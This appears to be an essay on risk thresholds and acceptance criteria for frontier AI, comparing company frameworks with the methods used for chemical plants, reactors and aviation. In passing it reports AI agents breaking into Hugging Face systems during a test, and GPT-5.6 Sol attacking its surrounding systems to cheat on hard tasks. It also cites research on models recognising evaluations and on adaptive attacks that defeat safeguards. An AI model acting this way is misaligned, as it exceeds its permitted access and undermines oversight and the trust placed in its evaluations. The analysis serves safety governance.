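The case of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, shows what such a trigger does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
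- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general aim.

Under the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. In July, agents built on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both events as reasons for strengthening safeguards during training.

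OpenAI paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra a Critical model. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. During this test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that escaped from a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

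This is strong evidence of ability, but applying the definition still required judgement, because it refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples concern a browser, its engine and an operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, although this was somewhat to its disadvantage.

In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The rollout began two days later, though at first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. The formal designation therefore did not by itself stop the release. The delays came earlier, while OpenAI was still collecting evidence and building safeguards.

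The real acceptance criterion is thus the phrase about sufficiently minimizing risk. It has the form of a limit, since OpenAI should not release a model that fails it, but OpenAI wrote the phrase, gave it no figure and judged for itself that Astra had met it. The published test results do not supply the missing figure. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt by an attacker were independent and no other safeguard existed, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be:

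1 − 0.915^10 = 59%

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers to block dangerous requests, monitors suspicious accounts more closely and has a team that disrupts misuse. The residual risk could therefore be far lower than this, but a refusal rate does not show how low it is.

OpenAI also tested whether its models would launch attacks that nobody had requested. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, it gave each model very hard hacking tasks and opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But the test covers only situations that OpenAI thought of, and OpenAI designed both the test and the safeguards.

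Reaching the threshold delayed a valuable product and restricted who could use its most dangerous abilities. A limit on capability would have kept Astra off the market altogether, and a limit on residual risk would have required OpenAI to say how likely severe harm still was.

### From a limit towards a goal at Anthropic

Anthropic used to have one of the plainest self-imposed limits. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Each capability threshold required a set of safeguards, called an "AI Safety Level" (ASL). The policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not implement them in time.

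Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. The latest version, 3.4, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaces it with several weaker commitments:

- *A floor.* Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it introduced in 2025 against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. They include classifiers that block dangerous requests, and controls against the theft of a model.
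- *Recommendations for the whole industry.* At each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic aims for this but says it cannot commit to it alone.
- *A Frontier Safety Roadmap.* This is a public list of planned safety improvements. Anthropic grades its own progress and calls the items "public goals" instead of hard commitments.
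- *Risk Reports.* Every three to six months, Anthropic will estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic also keeps a conditional limit. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. It can also end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This condition will rarely hold, because several companies are releasing comparable models within months of each other.

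"Highly capable" roughly means able to automate AI research. One of Anthropic's two tests for this is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In the policy's example, "effective" computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, so a doubled rate would mean two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not meet this test, even if AI tools were all that kept it from slowing down. The company reasons that such a trend may well continue without accelerating. It also admits that the threshold, on which the conditional limit depends, has been hard to define.

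The industry-wide recommendations now set a goal for the level of risk, where there used to be a limit. The Roadmap's items are also goals, but for safeguards. One is for Anthropic to become better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic could achieve every item while the remaining risk rose, because its models would also have become more capable.

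The old limit was also weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, describes an escape clause in earlier versions of the policy. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy at any time, and the criteria that Norwegian oil companies set for themselves had the same weakness.

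Holden Karnofsky, who led the change at Anthropic, makes a similar point when defending it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He concedes that people could easily believe the company had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic in the discussion of the post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, still objected, arguing that the change to a conditional policy was "massive" because the old text had been presented as unconditional.

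Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It also found the thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

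Some of the safeguards were also unachievable. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security that would stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and considers it "currently not possible". Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require a very expensive upgrade or a pause.

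Williams and Freund, however, argue that the pause pledge had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. An actual pause, they say, would have warned governments more credibly than a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptably high but justifies release anyway. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. On balance they still prefer the new policy, because they never thought a pause likely and would rather have an honest goal than a limit the company would not keep.

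That preference is reasonable if Anthropic's account of its situation is right. But competition explains only why Anthropic would not stop for long while others continued, not why it could not name, for example, a level of risk at which it would stop regardless of its rivals. Williams and Freund suggest smaller unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap or a board vote before the release of very capable models. Because Anthropic mostly sets and grades its own goals, outsiders cannot check its progress as easily as Swedes can count road deaths. Independent reviewers must examine a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, requests it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information.

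Anthropic has since said it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too. This is a statement of intention, and nobody could show that the company had failed to follow it.

### Marginal risk and careless rivals

Anthropic's change reflects a more general question of whether to judge a model by the risk it poses or by the risk it adds, called marginal risk. Marginal risk depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers compare a new model with unaided people, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. The same model can look dangerous compared with unaided people but harmless compared with competitors' models.

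The case for marginal risk is strong in some situations. If criminals can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict refusals by a new one will annoy honest users and protect hardly anyone. The difficulty is that the baseline moves with every release. Suppose a rule allows each new model to add at most 10% to the risk that already exists. After ten releases, each just within the rule, the total has grown by a factor of:

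1.1^10 = 2.6

Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, because the absolute risk rises even though no single step looks serious. One remedy is to compare each model with a baseline from a fixed date. Anthropic partly does this for new kinds of biological weapon. It asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist, and its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With this baseline, a new model does not look harmless just because models released after 2023, including those of rivals, can already do the same work.

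Some frameworks go beyond measuring marginal risk and let a company lower its safeguards in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

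Meta's 2025 framework uses a comparative threshold. A model is "critical" only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a Meta model arguably isn't critical if a competitor's model already enables the same attack.

Like the American standards for toxic air pollution, these clauses tie what one company must do to what its peers do, but they can lower the requirement instead of raising it. Suppose five developers block 99%, 98%, 95%, 90% and 60% of dangerous requests. A rule like the one for new American factories would require every new model to match the 99%. Under one of these clauses, the developer at 95% could cite the one at 60% and relax its safeguards to, say, 65%, which would still be more protective than its rival's. The next company could then cite both. OpenAI's conditions make this repeated weakening less likely, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

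Anthropic's present policy contains both tendencies. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so. This pulls towards the best performer and resembles the EU's best available techniques, which also have to be affordable. Anthropic has also promised to match its competitors' overall protection for highly capable models, and to delay if it has to, but only if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. In the example, this promise would probably not apply, because one developer is at 60%.

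Anthropic's own rules require some procedural steps when it relies on marginal risk. If it considers the industry's total risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, its Risk Report must analyse those competitors and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These steps make the reasoning visible, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic can justify this way.

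The EU code contains a narrower version. According to the Future of Life Institute's explorer, a model is exempt from the code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anybody can download. This is reasonable up to a point, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. The other commitments still apply, including the one on acceptance criteria. But the exemption covers more models whenever somebody publishes a stronger model, whether or not publishing it was safe.

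Comparison with existing systems need not lower safety standards. Ziosi and colleagues cite the European railway principle "globalement au moins aussi bon", which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. An unusually dangerous railway elsewhere does not lower that requirement. A rival clause, by contrast, applies only after someone has released a dangerous model.

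The table classifies the main instruments. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, it describes their 2025 frameworks.

| Instrument | Form | Who sets the level | What follows if a model exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | limit without a figure, plus a technology standard | provider | no lawful sale, once the duty applies |
| EU code for general-purpose models | self-written limit, plus "state of the art" | provider, supervised by the Commission | more safeguards, or no release |
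| Seoul commitments | limit in words | each company | promise not to develop or deploy; no legal sanction |
| California SB 53 | duty to state thresholds and follow them | developer; the law defines only severity | fine if the developer breaks its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | much the same as California's | developer | fine for breaking the law's duties, from 2027 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | goals, a floor of existing safeguards and a conditional limit | Anthropic | explanation in a Risk Report; delay only in certain competitive situations |
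| OpenAI | capability trigger, then a limit without a figure | OpenAI | stronger safeguards before release and, at Critical, during development |
| Google DeepMind | capability trigger | Google DeepMind | tighter security and a case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Meta | capability tripwire | Meta | no release, or a halt to development |
| xAI | numerical limit on answers to restricted requests | xAI | no deployment until the rate falls |

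## Can anyone check whether a numerical risk criterion is met?

A water company can check whether it meets the PFOA limit by sending a sample to a laboratory. No such test can show whether a chemical plant meets a limit of one in a million on its neighbours' yearly risk of death, so somebody has to calculate the risk. Engineers have checked such calculations by having several teams assess the same plant, comparing predictions with the accident record, and testing equipment over long periods. The results give little support for using the calculated risk as a precise pass mark, and somewhat more for less demanding uses.

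### Several teams, one ammonia plant

Between 1988 and 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated an exercise in which 11 teams from several countries analysed the risks of the same ammonia plant. One participant, Technica, planned to use its own software for both a fast analysis with the default settings and a detailed one with more manual preparation of the data, according to the project record on CORDIS, the EU's research database. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the teams' final results differed very widely and that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments* (Pasman and Fabiano) calls this spread an "Achilles heel" of risk analysis.

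A second exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 to find the causes. Seven teams, from organisations such as Britain's HSE and the Dutch research institute TNO, analysed an ammonia store with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten pressurised tanks, a pipeline and facilities for unloading ships and trucks. They received the same documents and visited the site once, and then each team used its own methods. Six of them calculated probabilities. The seventh counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause each accident. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, compared the results, including these:

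| Result | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly frequency with which a truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1.5 in 10 million | 3.7 in 1,000 | about 25,000 |
| Yearly frequency with which the refrigerated tank ruptures | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| Distance at which ammonia from a burst ship's tank could still kill 1% of people | 65 m | 10,000 m | about 150 |
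| Average radius of the 1-in-100,000 risk contour | 125 m | 1,310 m | 10 |
| Average radius of the one-in-a-million risk contour | 820 m | 1,676 m | 2 |

Much of the disagreement about frequencies came from mundane choices. For the same pipe, one team multiplied the failure rate per metre by a length of 10 metres, while others used 800 or 900. Some teams assumed the pipe was always in use, but one counted only 20 hours a year. The teams also took failure rates from different databases, or different rates from the same one.

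They then repeated the frequency calculations with common figures for pipe lengths, hours of use and deliveries. This greatly narrowed the spread for the pipes, where the highest estimate was now between 6 and 44 times the lowest. But the estimates for a burst truck tank still differed by a factor of about 3,000, and those for the unloading arm by 14,000. One team had divided the arm's failure into four causes, found data for only one and guessed the rest, and those guesses dominated its result.

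The teams also disagreed about what would happen after a release. When a ship's tank spills refrigerated ammonia onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates into a toxic cloud. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. They also interpreted "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that the whole contents would escape at once, as if the tank had vanished. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that part of the roof would break.

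A planner applying the Dutch limit of 1 in a million would keep homes out of an area four times as large if the most pessimistic team, rather than the most optimistic, had done the analysis. At a risk level of 1 in 100,000, the largest area was about 110 times the smallest.

The six teams that calculated probabilities did, however, largely agree on which accidents were most and least likely. They also agreed that the plant failed the Dutch benchmark for societal risk, though the organisers had invented an unusually dense population around it. The benchmark allows accidents that kill 10 people at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, and the teams' estimates at that frequency ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths. Very uncertain estimates can therefore still show clearly whether a criterion is met when the risk is far from the limit, and they can help an operator decide which hazard to tackle first.

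The exercise may overstate how much analysts' results usually differ, because its analysts had less contact with plant staff than is normal, as Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues point out in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*. But an ordinary permit application usually contains one team's analysis, so the official who reads it cannot tell how much another team would have disagreed.

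Prescribing a single method, as the Netherlands does, removes most of this disagreement, but the prescribed model may be poor. HSE (2022) compared models of ammonia clouds with measurements and found that some predictions agreed well with the data, but overall the predicted concentrations still differed by a factor of 10 to 100. Pasman and Fabiano also worry that a prescribed model discourages people from developing better ones.

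### Comparing predictions with reactor accidents

Accident records are a more direct test, but they grow slowly. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, point out that forty years without an accident are negligible evidence for a prediction of one accident in a million years. A plant whose true risk was a thousand times higher, at 1 in 1,000 per year, would still have a 96% chance of getting through forty years safely:

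0.999^40 = 0.96

Pooling many plants helps. The US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first large probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had operated for about 14,500 years in total. At the predicted rate, one would expect:

14,500 / 20,000 = 0.7 core melts

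More events occurred than predicted, but how many more depends on what counts as an event. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least as many events as were counted, if the prediction was right and the events were independent.

| What one counts | Events | Chance if the prediction was right |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima | 2 | 16% |
| The same, plus Chernobyl | 3 | 4% |
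| Every melted core at these three sites | 5 | 0.1% |

A defender of the prediction can use the first row, because the study analysed two American reactors and Chernobyl's was of a very different type. A critic can answer that a prediction of how often cores melt should cover all reactors. But the last row exaggerates the evidence against the prediction, because the calculation treats the three meltdowns at Fukushima as unrelated when a single tsunami caused them all. Some critics would also count partial meltdowns at early reactors, such as the one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

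People also disagree about what the predictions were supposed to cover. Many assessments of individual plants considered only equipment failures and human errors inside the plant and left out earthquakes and floods. Such an assessment can be correct about the risks it covers and still understate the total risk to people living nearby.

Past accidents also don't translate simply into present risk. Operators changed their training and equipment after Three Mile Island, so the early record may overstate the risk at today's plants. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, used a model that gives more weight to recent experience. They found that Fukushima increased the estimated risk of a meltdown somewhere in the world in the following year by a factor of ten. An estimate that one accident can change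 so much is not a very firm standard for judging predictions.

Restricting the comparison to similar reactors leaves too few accidents to test the predictions. American power reactors have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 years of operation. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per year. That range includes both the 1975 prediction and the NRC's figure of 1 in 10,000 for core damage, but it also includes a rate ten times higher than the NRC's figure.

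### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

Testing has the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose that a device has a probability p of failing in each trial, and that it has passed n independent trials without a failure. The chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, one looks for the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

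When p is small, the left side is very close to e^(−pn). Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, and so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a system that has run 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1 in 100.

Demonstrating the aviation figure of one in a billion per flight hour would therefore take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A single aircraft flying continuously would need about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. If one failure occurred, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n and the test would have to run more than 50% longer.

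Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) applied this kind of reasoning to flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also showed that using two programs instead of one does not reduce the testing needed. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, multiplying the probabilities gives a much smaller figure for both failing together, but this is valid only if they fail independently. Showing independence at such low rates would take as much testing as showing the final figure. In an earlier experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than independence would predict, probably because different programmers find the same parts of a problem hard.

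Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) explained the limit more intuitively in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an observer knows only that a program has run for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A much stronger conclusion requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the programmers worked, and confidence in that conclusion then comes mostly from the other evidence, not from the test.

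The rule gives a similar result for a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests to an AI model. If the safeguard has withstood 10,000 attempts to bypass it, its failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. If people made a million attempts a year, as many as 300 could succeed. That may be good enough for a request whose answer does little harm, but hardly for one that could lead to an epidemic.

### What regulators rely on instead

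Regulators of aircraft and reactors know they cannot observe these probabilities, so they support the calculation with requirements they can check. For example, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and an inspector can examine a design for single points of failure without knowing any probability.

Aviation authorities mostly assess software by inspecting how it was developed. Under DO-178C, an industry standard they accept, the most critical software has to satisfy 71 objectives, including tests that exercise the program's decisions in detail. The standard does not assign a failure rate to software that meets them. This approach has a good record overall, but it depends on classifying the danger correctly at the start. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract a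 fault in the system that pushed the nose down. That assumption made the fault look less dangerous, so the company let the system depend on a single sensor.

Regulators also study near misses, because these are common enough to count and a single one can reveal more about a plant than several decades without an accident. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. No accident had happened, but the NRC's staff later estimated that the problem had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage over a year.

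Rae and colleagues doubt that such risk estimates are accurate, but they think that producing them well probably helps people design safer systems. They recommend using the estimates mainly to find ways of reducing risk. This fits the ASSURANCE results, in which the teams' rankings agreed much better than their numbers.

### Are capability thresholds easier to check?

To check a capability threshold, an AI developer only has to test what a model does, without directly estimating harm. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better grounded but harder to check, so they would mainly use them indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. Starting from a risk threshold lets a company spend its safety budget consistently. If a cyber risk and a biological risk are both measured in expected harm, the company can see which needs more attention. A risk threshold also lets the company choose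 its safeguards, so it is not committed to one that may soon be obsolete.

A company could also use a risk threshold directly, by comparing a model's estimated risk with the threshold before release. Koessler and colleagues argue that the number should not be the only basis for a strict decision rule in either case.

The indirect use needs a risk model, which describes how a capability leads to harm and gives a probability for each step. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that this work is "still in its infancy". Most published figures measure capabilities, which are inputs to a risk model, and not the likelihood or severity of harm. Published scenarios usually cover one kind of risk and rarely trace it all the way to the harm. Estimates also tend to leave out how one step affects another.

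Surveys of experts offer a rough substitute. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With that AI capability but stricter screening of DNA orders and better safeguards on models, the estimate was 0.4%. These are informed opinions about events with almost no precedent, so nobody can check them against a record.

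### A worked estimate and its range

An invented risk model shows where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose 10 groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and a new AI model would raise each group's chance of success by 2 percentage points if it helped them. Its safeguards fail to stop 5% of the groups, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected number of additional deaths is:

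10 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 100 per year

None of these inputs is known well. Suppose that each could plausibly be three times higher or lower, with 90% confidence, and that the errors are independent. Some errors will then cancel out, so the range for the product is narrower than the extremes. For four inputs with errors of this size, on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is:

3^√4 = 9

The estimate therefore ranges from about 11 to 900 deaths a year. The range can be wider if the errors are not independent. For instance, a model that gives better advice might also attract more groups. If all four inputs were three times too low, the true figure would be 8,100.

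Now suppose that society accepts at most 200 additional deaths a year from such a model. Following the indirect method, a developer can keep the other three inputs at their central values and work out how much the model may help:

200 / (10 × 0.05 × 10,000) = 0.04

The capability threshold would be an increase of 4 percentage points in a group's chance of success. A laboratory trial could in principle measure this increase, so the developer would no longer have to estimate deaths before each release. But the other three inputs are still uncertain by a combined factor of about 6.7, so the right threshold could be anywhere from 0.6 to 27 percentage points. The indirect method makes the criterion easier to check, but its main weakness is that the threshold may be in the wrong place, however carefully the model is tested against it.

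### What a large laboratory trial could and couldn't show

The most direct evidence on the model's contribution comes from a randomised trial published in 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models as well as the internet completed the core of the work, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

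So few people succeeded that this comparison is not very informative. The internet group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval runs very roughly from 9 points in that group's favour to 6 points in the AI group's favour. The 4-point threshold in the invented case lies inside that interval, so even a trial of this size could not show whether a model had crossed it.

The researchers therefore also combined the results of the separate tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might thus have made people somewhat worse at the task or more than twice as good. The uncertainty grows if a project needs several such tasks in a row. For three tasks, provided that the same factor applies to each, the combined effect is:

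| | One task | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 0.74 | 0.4 |
| Central estimate | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| High end | 2.62 | 18 |

Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many participants. The participants had also used models from mid-2025, which developers had replaced by the time the results appeared. They were novices working on harmless substitutes. A determined group with some training might benefit more from an AI model, or it might already know what it could learn from the model.

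### Capability scores are uncertain too

Quick automated tests are cheaper than laboratory trials, and developers can repeat them for every model, but the results can be very imprecise. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. If a company had set a capability threshold at 40 hours, about a working week, this result would not have shown whether the model was above or below it.

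The main reason is that METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. If a model completes nearly all of the tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and it cautioned in June 2026 that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The measurements are therefore least precise for the most capable models, which thresholds are meant to identify.

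A model may also behave differently during a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This does not show that the model acts on the difference, but it removes a reason to assume that it can't. Volkswagen used ordinary software to make diesel cars recognise official emissions tests and reduce their pollution only then. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered this by measuring cars in normal traffic. That method is harder to apply to a model whose dangerous abilities should never appear in normal use.

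### Attackers who adapt and harms without precedent

The rule of three assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. This is reasonable for a valve, but less so for an AI safeguard, because attackers learn from their failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for AI models with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the adapted attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

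Attackers can also share what they learn. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past a safeguard using a method that works every time, and the attacker publishes that method, the safeguard will fail almost every time someone copies it until the developer responds. Measuring how long skilled attackers take to find a general method, and how fast the developer can block it, would therefore probably be more informative than counting blocked requests.

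Very rare and very large harms create a different problem, because the most important uncertainty may be whether the analysis is right at all. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) set this out in *Probing the Improbable*. Suppose an assessment concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the assessment contains a serious mistake. If it does, suppose the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about:

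1/1,000 × 1/1,000 + 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000

The possibility of a mistake makes the real risk a thousand times higher than the calculated one in a billion. Making the calculation more precise would barely change the real figure, but an independent check of the assumptions could change it a lot. Such mistakes are plausible, since experienced teams disagreed by factors of thousands about the risk from an ammonia store that used decades-old technology.

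### What each kind of criterion requires someone to measure

| Criterion | What someone has to find out | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | whether the likelihood and severity of harm are below the line | the error must be smaller than the distance to the line |
| Goal for risk | the same, or at least whether the risk is falling | analysts must use the same method each time |
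| ALARP | how much risk the next measure removes, and its cost | the measure may interact with other safeguards |
| Technology standard | which safeguards are in use, and whether they work as well as the best available | compliance leaves the remaining risk unknown |
| Capability threshold | what the model can do | tests may miss abilities, and the step from ability to harm is uncertain |

Checking a limit requires the most accurate estimate. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system that may fail dangerously at most 10 times in 10 million flight hours and is estimated to do so 8 times. The estimate is useful only if its error is less than 2. Few risk assessments come close to that accuracy. Checking a goal requires less accuracy, because a method that always overstates the risk by a factor of five can still show correctly that the risk has halved. The comparison is no longer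 reliable if the analysts change their method between the two estimates, or if the hazard changes so much that the method no longer overstates the risk by the same factor.

Whether a model meets the criterion can also depend on which estimate is compared with the limit. In the invented AI case, the central estimate was 100 deaths a year, meaning the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. The mean is about 240, because the small chance of a very large figure pulls it up. The cautious upper estimate, which the true figure has a 5% chance of exceeding, is 900. The model would meet a limit of 200 on the central estimate but not on the mean, and a limit of 500 on the mean but not on the upper estimate.

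Regulators differ on which value from an uncertain risk estimate they compare with a criterion. The NRC generally compares mean values with its numerical guidelines, while EPA has traditionally used cautious upper estimates of how strongly a chemical causes cancer. The mean suits someone who wants to minimise expected deaths over many decisions. But it can depend heavily on the least certain part of the range, so a small change in an assumption about extreme cases may change whether the criterion is met. An upper estimate protects people better if the analysts have been too optimistic, but it sometimes leads regulators to forbid activities that are safe enough.

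An upper estimate also gives companies a stronger reason to learn more about the risk. If better trials reduced the overall uncertainty in the invented case from a factor of nine to a factor of three, and the central estimate stayed at 100, the upper estimate would fall from 900 to 300 and the mean from about 240 to 125. The developer would then meet the limit of 500 on either basis without having changed the model. The trials could also show that the central estimate had been too low, and then the developer would need better safeguards to pass.

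## How could a limit, a goal and a technology standard be worded for AI models?

A usable clause must turn a worry about biological weapons or cyberattacks into something an inspector can check. Many AI developers' policies refer to "meaningful uplift", the extra ability a model gives an attacker. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), such phrases identify the right danger but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy 17% for turning its risk tolerance into measurable criteria, partly because it did not explain what "meaningful" and "significantly" meant.

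The consequences also need precise wording. Behrens and Özcan compared how Anthropic and OpenAI, under their 2024 policies, would have treated a model that could help a science student create a pathogen. Anthropic would have halted both development and release, and OpenAI only release. In the four older industries they studied, countries choose different figures. France's figure for reactor core damage, for instance, is ten times stricter than the American one. But within a country, all companies of the same type must meet the same standard.

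### Numbers that researchers have proposed

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a model poses an intolerable risk if it does any of the following for someone attempting a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack:

- It raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It makes the attack plan at least 25 points more accurate or complete, on a scale of 100.
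- It takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert level, if that is a gain of at least 10 points.

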